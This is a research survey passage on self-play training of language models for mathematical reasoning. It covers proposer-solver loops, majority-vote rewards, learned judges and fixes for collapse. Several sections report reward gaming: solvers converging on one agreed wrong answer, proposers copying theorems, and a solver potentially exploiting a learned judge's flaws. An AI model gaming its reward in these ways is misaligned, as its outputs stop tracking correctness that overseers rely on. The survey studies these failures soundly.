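There may be no program that can check the answer to a question written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the solver answer each question ten times and treats the most common answer as correct.

The proposer and solver start as copies of one model and train separately. In each round, the proposer trains first and then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps a question only if the solver's most common answer appears three to seven times in ten attempts. The solver then trains on the remaining questions, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one.

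If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions, with a minimum of 0. Five matching answers earn 1, three earn 0.6 and nine earn 0.2. The difficulty reward would instead pay 0.9 for a problem solved once in ten attempts. Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a theoretical lower bound on how much the solver can still improve on a question. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. There is a practical reason too, because when few answers agree, the question may be ambiguous and the vote is less likely to be right.

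However, p measures how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose the solver gives the right answer three times in ten and the same wrong answer five times. Then p is one half, the proposer gets the maximum reward, and the solver trains towards the wrong answer. This is the sharpening problem from the theory of training on a model's own agreement.

Huang and colleagues measured how often the vote was right by comparing it with the answers of a stronger model. They used GPT-4o on 200 questions from each round and Gemini on a larger sample. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B and its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

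| Round | Benchmark score, percent | Votes that match GPT-4o, percent | Votes that match Gemini, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.58 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 46.52 | not reported | 42.2 |

The questions got harder. The solver from round 1 answered 59 percent of that round's questions correctly but only 47 percent of those from round 3. Meanwhile, the vote became less reliable, and by the fourth round more than half of the answers the solver trained on were probably wrong. The two stronger models make mistakes too, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both columns fall steadily.

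The score rose 6.5 points by round 3, with 5.5 of them gained in the first round, then fell 2.6 points in the fourth. The 4-billion-parameter model improved until about half of its votes were wrong, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, when about 71 percent of its votes were still right. Huang and colleagues therefore doubt that wrong votes are the only cause of the decline. When one set of parameters played both roles, the score peaked after the first round, and by round 3 only 32.6 percent of the votes were right.

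Even so, R-Zero did as well as training on human-written problems with known answers. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.07 with R-Zero, 48.99 with the human problems, and 51.34 with R-Zero followed by the human problems. Huang and colleagues also removed the instruction to write mathematics problems, so that the proposer could ask about anything. The mathematics scores barely changed, which suggests that much of the gain comes from general habits of reasoning or answering rather than from new mathematics.

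Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, tested that possibility more directly. They gave an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B a one-paragraph description of a topic and had it write questions as the proposer and answer them as the solver. The solver answered each question four times, and the proposer earned a reward of 1 unless all four answers agreed or all four differed. Accuracy rose from 79.1 to 94.8 percent on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0 to 60.0 percent on linear equations.

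A control experiment then replaced the vote with a reward for putting the answer in the right format, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy still rose to 82.6 percent on multiplication and 55.3 percent on equations, so formatting explains about a fifth of the gain on multiplication and about 70 percent of the gain on equations. The vote's remaining advantage of 4.7 points on equations is fragile, because the test has only 100 questions and the scores come from the best point in each training run. The multiplication result is more convincing.

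One published example shows how a vote can go wrong. The proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, dropped the decimals and answered 235. If the solver makes the same mistake in most attempts, 235 wins the vote and is treated as correct, and training reinforces the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct errors the model makes consistently.

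### How much a trained proposer adds

All three projects also ran a version in which the proposer wrote problems but received no training of its own. The table compares their scores on mathematics, in percent.

| System and test | Start | Proposer not trained | Proposer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B, six benchmarks | 27.5 | 36.0 | 38.4 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B, seven benchmarks | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.1 |
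| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B, seven benchmarks | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.6 |
| Self-questioning, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-questioning, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |

In every row except R-Zero's smaller model, more than two thirds of the gain came without training the proposer, from practising on problems that a pretrained model can already write when asked. This weakens the comparison with AlphaZero, where the opponent's growing strength kept the practice useful.

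The runs were short, however, and a trained proposer may matter more over time. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiment, a fixed proposer helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer tended to write.

### A judge that learns

Chu and colleagues replaced the vote with a judge, a model that scores each answer between 0 and 1. Their system, J-Zero, trains the solver to raise its score and the proposer to write tasks on which the solver scores badly. An impossible task could therefore earn the proposer a high reward. To limit this problem, J-Zero trains the solver only on the tasks where its scores vary most from one answer to the next.

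The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one ought to be better. Besides preferring the solver's answers to the proposer's, it learns to prefer answers built up from parts. The proposer splits a task into smaller questions, the solver answers each one, and the proposer combines the results. The judge then trains to score the combined answer above the solver's direct answer. If J is the judge's raw score, before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, training reduces

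−log σ(J(better) − J(worse))

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the judge scores the better answer 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

The labels "better" and "worse" are assumed from how each answer was produced. Chu and colleagues checked them by asking another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers in each pair. It chose the solver's answer over the proposer's 88 percent of the time at first and about 66 percent later. It chose the combined answer only 21 percent of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, though this later rose to 70 to 80 percent. Most of the pairs involving combined answers were therefore probably mislabeled early in training.

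J-Zero still did better than R-Zero. On seven mathematics benchmarks, J-Zero raised Qwen3-4B from 44.3 to 51.2 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for R-Zero, and Qwen3-8B from 45.4 to 55.3 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for R-Zero. In the same comparison, J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds of training, while R-Zero peaked at round 2.

Over a wider set of benchmarks with checkable answers, including mathematics, J-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model rose from 44.9 to 52.7 with a fixed judge and to 54.4 with a judge that kept learning. Training the judge therefore added 1.7 of the 9.5 points, although it also kept the model improving after the version with a fixed judge had levelled off. The judge started as a published reward model already trained to tell better answers from worse, so much of J-Zero's advantage may come from that model's outside knowledge, even though J-Zero uses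 no outside problems.

A judge also offers less protection than the other verifiers against convincing mistakes. Python's output does not depend on how plausible the solver's answer looks, but a judge learns its standards from examples, and a solver can learn to exploit any flaws in those standards. The main evidence that this did not become a serious problem in J-Zero comes from human-written benchmarks with known answers.

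### Playing real games

Training on real games is the most literal test of the AlphaZero analogy, but it is uncertain whether what a model learns from them carries over to mathematics. *SPIRAL* (2025) reported that it does, after self-play on three text games (tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker and a simple negotiation over resources). *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to many more games and added controls.

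Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games by filling in the rules of fixed templates, so that it could not change how a game awards a win. A second model, from a different family, wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and they rejected any game whose two versions gave different results. With the original three, this made 29 families of games and 336 variants.

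The model first learned to imitate transcripts of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing the games against itself and reasoning about each move. It then trained by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

For the first stage, Li and colleagues compared several kinds of transcript from the same larger model. One control used non-game problems, 43 percent of them from mathematics competitions. Another kept only the moves from the new games and deleted the reasoning. Every version except the moves-only control used the same amount of text. The table gives the average percentage score on five mathematics benchmarks before any self-play.

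| Model | Start | New games, moves only | Non-game problems | *SPIRAL*'s three games | New games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.5 | 10.7 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.4 | 7.2 | 44.4 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.2 | 2.7 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 16.1 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 12.3 | 17.2 |

On three of the four models, training on transcripts of the new games improved performance in mathematics more than training on transcripts about mathematics and logic problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the games helped because many of the betting and negotiation games require arithmetic. But the models trained only on moves did far worse than the models they started from, so the gains came from imitating the larger model's written reasoning, not from self-play.

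The second stage, self-play, had a small effect. Averaged over 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, self-play on the new games raised Qwen3-4B from 62.5 to 64.9 percent, after imitation had raised it from 45.5. The other models gained 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points. With *SPIRAL*'s three games, self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. With the new games, Qwen3-4B gained an average of 6.5 points on the three logic benchmarks and about 1.2 points on the other ten, including the five in mathematics.

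Even these gains depended on how training scored wins. Many games favour the player who moves first, so training compares each result with the one expected for that player's seat (first or second). *SPIRAL* keeps a running average for each game and seat, which works for three games but not for hundreds of variants that the model rarely revisits. With that method, two of the four models were slightly worse after self-play on the new games than before.

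Li and colleagues instead estimate the expected result by combining the results of other recent plays of the same game with a prediction based on its rules and size. Suppose the four other plays from one seat averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1. The two count equally, so the expected result is 0.3, and a win is 0.7 above it while a loss is 1.3 below. The full method also adjusts for the board position at each move.

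These models improved mostly through imitation, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which owed all of its strength to self-play. The experiment suggests that skill at small games carries over only weakly to mathematics, even with exact rules and an equal opponent. It does not show what self-play would achieve without the imitation stage.

### Better odds or new abilities

A higher benchmark score can mean that the solver has learned to solve new problems, or only that it succeeds more often on problems it could already solve. To separate the two, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared 3- and 7-billion-parameter code models before and after self-play training with Absolute Zero, allowing up to 2,048 attempts at each problem from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

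The self-play models did better than the original models when given few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. For example, suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and 0.1 percent. With one attempt at each problem, its expected score rises from 25.5 to 45 percent. With 500 attempts, it falls from over 99 percent to about 70 percent, because the model is now much less likely to solve the second problem even once.

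The result suggests that self-play added few abilities, but it does not show that self-play removed any, because the drop at high numbers of attempts was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues argue that Absolute Zero can never exceed the base model's capacity, because training cannot make a solution more likely if the model never produces it. But a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on how many attempts the solver can make. Training on easier problems can also make a solution likely enough to find when it previously was not, as Prakash and Buvanesh showed with path-finding puzzles. Chae and colleagues found no sign of this, but they tested only two fairly small models.

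They also compared how many of a model's parameters stayed exactly the same under self-play, ordinary reinforcement learning on given problems, and supervised training on example answers.

| Training method | Parameters unchanged, 3B model | Parameters unchanged, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 7 percent | 3 percent |
| Self-play (Absolute Zero) | 59 percent | 46 percent |
| Reinforcement learning on given problems | 98 percent | 94 and 98 percent (two models) |

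Self-play changed far more of the model than reinforcement learning on given problems did. Chae and colleagues link this to the model both writing and solving the problems. The comparison uses finished models that different groups trained on different data, so other differences in training may explain some of the gap. Chae and colleagues leave open whether the wider changes make a model more likely to forget earlier skills.

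In both types of reinforcement learning, the solver's answers became less varied during training. During self-play, the proposer's output stayed more varied than the solver's, and the problems became harder. Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer drives the improvement. The supply of varied problems may matter more than rewarding the proposer for difficulty, since an untrained proposer already brings most of the gain. Also, when Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward like R-Zero's, which peaks at a solve rate of one half, accuracy fell by about 2 percent.

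### Gains over repeated rounds

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 tasks each without examples and estimated how many distinct kinds of task each set contained. The two most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored about 12 and 11. When a model could draw on a pool of 175 example tasks, the score rose to 29, higher than the pool's own score of 20. The tasks were general instructions, not mathematics, but the result suggests that a small pool of outside examples can greatly widen the range of tasks a proposer writes.

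Yu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, over repeated rounds on answers that each model had labelled itself. By the third round, average scores on mathematics benchmarks had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the larger. Later rounds raised scores only slightly or lowered them, much as in R-Zero. Yu and colleagues attribute this to mistakes building up in the labels. The models labelled answers but did not write problems, so the experiment suggests that training on self-labelled answers can be enough to make a model plateau after a few rounds, even without a proposer that runs out of new problems.

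## Why the loops stall, and what repairs them

Yu and colleagues attributed their plateau to mistakes in the model's own labels. Other researchers have looked for further causes, mostly by analyzing R-Zero, and nearly all their experiments use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 percent by round 3, then fell to 34.6 percent by round 10.

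The usual warning signs do not reveal this decline. During a 15-round run of R-Zero, Wang and colleagues tracked how much the solver's rewards varied, how unpredictable its output was, and two measures of variety in wording. All four fluctuated but showed no clear change as accuracy fell. Their own measure, the learnable information gain, gave an earlier signal. They stop training once this measure has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. Stopping preserves the score already reached, but further progress requires finding out what went wrong.

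### Repetition under varied wording

R-Zero already penalizes repetition. It groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and the proposer loses more reward when its question falls into a larger group. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found two gaps in this rule. It compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares only wording, so it can miss questions that have different words but the same math. For example, one question might ask how many chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and another how many motorcycles and cars make up 35 vehicles with 94 wheels. Both are solved by the equations x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94.

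GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71 to 84 percent during training, even as the repetition penalty fell. Li, Huang and colleagues found similar repetition within a single round. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 200 of R-Zero's round-5 questions by type for them, and the three largest types contained 59.5 percent of the questions. Grouping by BLEU, which measures word overlap, had split the largest type into 22 groups. The penalty depends on group size, so if those groups were equal in size, each question would receive only one twenty-second of the penalty it should have received.

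R-Diverse compares methods of solution instead of wording. A code model writes a short Python program that solves each question, with generic names in place of chickens or cars, and a second model turns the program into a list of numbers. Questions with similar programs get similar lists. The system stores the lists from all earlier rounds and subtracts this penalty from the proposer's reward:

½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25)

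Here m is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question, and a is its average similarity to all of them. If m is 0.9 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The part of the reward that depends on difficulty never exceeds 0.5, so a near-copy loses at least half of it. The m term discourages copying one old question, and the a term discourages writing many questions in a familiar area. The solver also practises on old questions, which make up 30 percent of its training set, to avoid forgetting earlier skills.

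R-Diverse improved in each of five rounds on Qwen3-4B, while R-Zero fell from 49.1 percent back to 42.9, about where it began. Removing the memory of earlier rounds, including the practice on old questions, lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. But a second group running the same method found a much smaller advantage. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, taking each method's best round.

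| Who ran the comparison | Qwen3-4B before training | R-Zero | R-Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues | 42.6 | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | 46.2 | 49.1 | 49.8 |

The lead over R-Zero shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7. The two groups also got different scores for the same untrained model, so their testing procedures must differ, and part of the original lead may depend on those procedures.

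### Blocking some of the proposer's words

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) block a random 15 or 25 percent of the proposer's tokens, the word pieces a language model chooses from as it writes. They draw a new random set for every batch and spare the few tokens that the question format needs. If the proposer has settled on a stock template, some of the template's words will often be blocked, and because the blocked set keeps changing, the proposer cannot learn one fixed workaround. Unlike R-Diverse, the method needs no additional models.

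With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, Qwen3-8B averaged 43.8 percent on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, compared with 39.4 for ordinary R-Zero and 38.9 for the untrained model. R-Zero alone therefore barely helped in this experiment. The gain from blocking came from competition problems. On AMC, an American school competition, the score rose from 40.8 to 51.7 percent, though the standard errors were 7.7 and 3.6 points. On the broader MATH500 set, it fell from 69.9 to 68.1. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained one point with 15 percent blocked and lost 1.8 with 25 percent blocked. Dineen and colleagues suggest this is because a small model has fewer ways to say the same thing.

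Dineen and colleagues traced most of R-Zero's collapse to the step from round 1 to round 2. With the 8B model, average agreement among the solver's answers jumped from 71 to 92 percent in that step, which means the questions had become too easy, and then levelled off. Measures of wording barely changed. By the last round, only 6.4 percent of R-Zero's questions were in the difficulty range that the solver trains on, compared with 17.6 percent under dropout. R-Zero's original developers had reported that its questions got harder, but they measured accuracy against GPT-4o's answers. Dineen and colleagues measured agreement, and they trained the solver on the proposer's stated answers instead of the majority vote.

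A better score could have come from the new problems or from some side effect of dropout on the loop. One experiment tested this using the last round's questions from the 8B runs, keeping only those whose answers GPT-5-mini reproduced independently. A fresh 4B model scored 30.1 percent before training, 41.3 after training on the dropout questions, and 38.2 after training on R-Zero's instead. The advantage therefore comes from the questions themselves.

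Dropout did not make the proposer's answers more reliable. In every version, the share that were correct fell from between 56 and 81 percent in the first round to between 32 and 39 percent in the last. Dropout also lowered the average score by 1.4 points when an 8B proposer wrote problems for a 4B solver.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorts about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 groups and gives the proposer extra reward for questions in groups it has rarely visited. This raised the AMC score 4.0 points above R-Zero's, but it means the human-written problems define what counts as variety.

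### Flawed problems in the training set

Varied questions are no use if they are badly posed. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 questions from each round of R-Zero for missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguous definitions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in round 1 to 39.5 percent in round 5. R-Zero keeps only the questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, and among those the share was 27.6 percent. A question with a missing condition tends to produce scattered answers, which the filter treats as a sign of useful difficulty.

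One experiment tested whether flawed questions matter by training a model on each of two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were flawed in one set and repaired in the other. The model scored 46.2 percent before training, 46.5 percent after training on the flawed set, and 49.9 percent after training on the repaired set. The flawed questions, which made up two fifths of their set, therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of the rest.

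R-Quest first trains the solver to answer "invalid" when a question has a flaw, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. During self-play, the proposer loses reward when the solver answers "invalid" in more than half of nine attempts. A frozen copy of the starting model also compares each question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any is of the same type. If a fraction p of the batch is of that type, the question passes with probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43 percent when p is 0.1 and 6 percent when p is 0.3. R-Quest scored highest in its tenth and last round, 5.75 points above the untrained model. It needs a stronger outside model only before self-play begins.

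R-Quest changes both the questions the solver sees and the proposer's reward, so it cannot show which matters more. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a task from Absolute Zero, predicting what a Python program will print. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran and printed the same thing twice. The solver earned a reward either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its other answers. Under the agreement reward, an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earned 12/16. The proposer earned 1 minus the solve rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

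They repeated the experiment with a tiny artificial language that has 15 operations on whole numbers and always returns one whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training, in percent.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python (14 before training) | Artificial language (53 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | real output | real output | 71 | 61 |
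| On | real output | agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | own claim | agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | own claim | real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | real output | agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | own claim | agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, every filtered run learned and every unfiltered run collapsed, whatever the reward. When the reward depended on agreement, the solver could earn it most easily by giving the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, it agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. Solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed because the proposer drifted towards programs whose output varies between runs. For example, a program may print an unordered set of words, which Python may list in a different order each time, so a single run is a poor check on the solver's answer.

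Programs in the artificial language cannot produce ambiguous output, so solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting level even without the filter. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. The test for this language has only 150 questions, so a difference of a few points, such as 58 against 60, could be chance. The evidence that the filter helps the solver learn comes mainly from the Python experiments.

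### A better-informed proposer can speed collapse

Without the filter, and with a solver rewarded for agreement, the solver collapsed to near zero with either proposer. It collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer had access to the real outputs than when the proposer relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

Their explanation is that a proposer with access to the truth writes clean, well-structured programs. On such programs the solver's 16 attempts can quickly settle on one answer. Once they all agree, the reward is at its maximum, so nothing pushes the solver back towards the correct answer if the agreed one is wrong. Better problems thus speed up learning of whatever the solver's reward favours. With the filter on, the same two rewards gave 67 percent accuracy, so the informed proposer does no harm by itself. The explanation is plausible, but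 Pu and colleagues did not test it separately, and it fits poorly with their observation that answers agree most easily on ambiguous tasks.

They also let a fixed share of the bad programs through the filter, in the version where both rewards rely on the model's own judgement. When 5 percent got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks widened from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent when 20 percent got through, but it fell to 0.4 percent when 40 percent did. A broader test that mixed in other tasks still looked normal at the 40 percent level, so anyone watching only that score would have missed the collapse.

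A strict filter prevents collapse but not the plateau. Late in the strictest run, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. The solver improved quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks kept arriving, more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old ones, and then stopped improving. Admitting some bad programs did not help, because the proposer was running out of new tasks at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

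### Errors that the answer key shares

A program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. Chauhan and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to make known errors. They used examples in which "at most n" meant "fewer than n", and others in which "the k-th smallest" was counted from zero, so that the 2nd smallest became the 3rd. They then ran expert iteration, in which the model repeatedly wrote task descriptions and programs to carry them out, tried to predict the results from the descriptions alone, and trained on its correct predictions.

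For this loop to correct an error directly, a task has to pass three gates:

1. The proposer must write a task on which the error gives a wrong answer.
2. The answer key must differ from the answer that the error gives.
3. The solver must produce the key's answer in at least one of its eight attempts, but not in all of them, because the loop discards tasks that are always or never solved.

Suppose a task asks how many of the prices 4, 7, 9 and 12 are at most 9. The right answer is 3, but a model that reads "at most" as "below" answers 2. The task passes the first gate because 9 is in the list, so the two readings give different answers. If the same model also writes the program that produces the answer key, the program counts prices below 9 and returns 2. The task then fails the second gate, and training rewards the wrong answer.

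In the first round, the model's own code gave the misreading's answer on every task that Chauhan and colleagues could check, 431 in one run and 430 in another. They compared this with an independent answer key, from a program that the model's version from before the fine-tuning wrote from the same description. The table shows the share of correct answers after three rounds on test questions where the misreading gives a wrong answer.

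| Run | After fine-tuning, before the loop | Key from the model's own code | Independent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong misreading, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Strong misreading, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Weaker misreading, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Weaker misreading, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

In the first run with the independent key, six rounds raised the share to 0.88. These results are an upper limit on what an independent key can do, because the experimenters knew that the key's author did not make the error. Someone running a real loop does not know which errors to look for, and different models often make the same ones.

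Almost no tasks that could correct the other misreading passed the third gate. The model counted from zero in at least 99 percent of its attempts. In the first round, the independent key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks, but the solver so rarely gave the right answer that only one task entered training. After six rounds, the model still counted from zero in 96 percent of its attempts. In one later run, the model suddenly began to drop the misreading after training on eight of these tasks, and Chauhan and colleagues could not say why.

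Running the code worked well for errors about what code does. The original model answered that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number, 54. The model made this mistake in 61 percent of attempts on such ties. After three rounds with real outputs as the answer key, it did so in 4 percent.

### Wrong rules in place of old ones

Some corrections caused new mistakes. As the model learned to include the limit in "at most", it also began to include the next value above the limit when the limit was missing from the list. For example, it listed 17 among the prices that are at most 16. The old misreading had given the right answer on these lists. The model overcounted in 18 to 38 percent of attempts on them after three rounds with the independent key, and in 46 percent in the run that reached 0.88 on the main test. On a test containing only the questions that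 the misreading got wrong, the problem would have looked almost completely fixed.

The training tasks could not rule out the new rule. Only four of the 10,924 tasks about limits had a list without the limit, so "include the limit" and "include everything up to the next value" almost always gave the same answer. Also, 11 percent of the 840 training solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could analyze wrongly included a value above the limit but still reached the right total.

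They then explicitly asked the proposer for lists without the limit. It wrote none in 2,061 tasks. It often changed the description instead, for example by adding that the limit itself does not count, which made the old misreading correct. The model from before the fine-tuning wrote the requested lists in 27 percent of its tasks, though it also sometimes rewrote the description. The total failure therefore came from the fine-tuning examples, all of which had the limit in the list. Because the fine-tuned proposer never wrote the requested tasks, it remains unknown whether practising on them would remove the wrong rule.

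The loops in this study were small, with as few as 76 training examples in a round, and results varied widely between runs. A similar wrong rule for remainders appeared in a control run that never trained on the relevant cases. The evidence is strongest for "at most", where the new mistake appeared in all four runs with the independent key.

### Difficulty as a measure of value

The difficulty reward doesn't measure what the solver would learn from a problem. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which applies self-play to software repair, gives the example of tasks that are hard only because they need knowledge missing from the training material. The difficulty scale also shifts as the solver changes. Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* by measuring difficulty with a fixed optimization program.

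*CompassPlay* instead estimates whether practising on a new problem would make the solver better at a chosen set of reference problems. Let the loss on a problem measure how improbable the solver finds a correct solution. The gradient g of this loss is a list with one number per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g_ref be the gradient for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the new problem reduces the reference loss by about

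η (g · g_ref)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. This number also grows with the length of g, so a problem can score highly just because its gradient is long. The reward therefore divides by both lengths:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a solver has only two parameters and g_ref is (3, 4). The table compares three problems that could all have the same solve rate.

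| Gradient of the new problem | g · g_ref | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| (30, −10) | 50 | 0.32 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

The second problem has the largest product, but most of its gradient points in a different direction. Like the difficulty reward, this formula gives zero to problems that the solver always or never solves.

The coding experiment used the tasks from Absolute Zero and a 7-billion-parameter code model. The reference was a set of 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions. The proposer never saw them, and the solver never trained on them. The table gives average scores over the last quarter of training, with the standard deviation across runs for results based on three runs.

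| Training | Runs | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver, and proposer with the difficulty reward | 3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Solver, and proposer with the gradient reward | 3 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

Training only the solver gave 48.0 percent on mathematics, about the same as the 47.7 percent from also training the proposer for difficulty, although the 48.0 comes from a single run. The two roles share parameters here, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned. The result agrees with the earlier comparisons, in which most of the gain came with an untrained proposer.

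The gradient reward's lead of 2.7 points in mathematics is smaller than the spread between its own three runs. It also took more processor time, 95 hours against 71. When both methods had used about 69 hours, the lead was 0.7 points in mathematics and 1.0 in coding. The gradient reward still needed far less processor time per step than training a copy of the solver on each group of new problems to see how much it improved, which took 109 hours for a tenth as many steps.

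### Copying in the Lean version

*CompassPlay* trained a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover on Bailey and colleagues' target problems. The proposer wrote each new problem from a target that the solver had already proved. No outside reference set was available, so the reference gradient came from the solver's proof of that target.

The proposer soon began to copy the theorems it was shown. A theorem with its variables renamed has nearly the same proof, and so nearly the same gradient, which makes the cosine close to 1. By round 75, 96 percent of the problems eligible for a reward were near-copies. From round 40 onwards, fewer than 1 percent were copies under the difficulty reward.

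To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, 1 − J. J is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both statements, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 1 and J = 0.95 gets a reward of 0.05, while a new problem with a cosine of 0.5 and J = 0.4 gets 0.30. The copying rate then stayed below 0.5 percent.

With the novelty factor, the gradient reward solved 2,031 targets in 150 rounds and the difficulty reward solved 2,010, with only one run of each. The gradient reward reached the difficulty reward's final total in 93 rounds, with 40 percent less processor time, but progress is slow by that stage, so a small lead in targets translates into many rounds. The version that mostly produced copies also solved about three more targets on average than the difficulty reward did. If these renamed theorems are as useful as the difficulty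 reward's new ones, the invented problems may not have been contributing much in this setup.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) also chooses problems for what they would teach, not only for how often the solver fails. Its system records the solver's recurring mistakes and their causes, then steers the proposer towards them while leaving it some freedom to explore. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 72.3 percent on mathematical reasoning, 4.5 points above R-Zero.

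### With a perfect proof checker

A perfect proof checker would make the majority vote unnecessary, which would prevent the collapse into confident agreement on wrong answers. It would also remove the ambiguous tasks that spoiled Pu and colleagues' Python runs, because a formal statement has one exact meaning and checking the same proof always gives the same result. A solver also could not earn a reward by reaching the right total through wrong steps, since the checker examines every step.

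Flawed problems are harder to exclude. If the proposer forgets a necessary condition, the statement is usually false, and the solver wastes attempts on it but learns nothing wrong. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. A solver can prove Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines from the assumptions x > 3 and x < 2, and Lean will accept the proof. If the contradiction is well hidden, the solver will find it only occasionally, and the proposer will receive as large a difficulty reward as it would for a real theorem. A system could test for this by asking the solver to derive a falsehood from the assumptions alone, but a failed attempt would not prove that the assumptions are consistent.

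Misreadings also get past the proof checker when problems start in ordinary language. A model that reads "at most 9" as "fewer than 9" will write n < 9 in Lean, and the checker will verify proofs of the wrong theorem. Problems that a model writes directly in Lean avoid this fault because there is no earlier text to misread.

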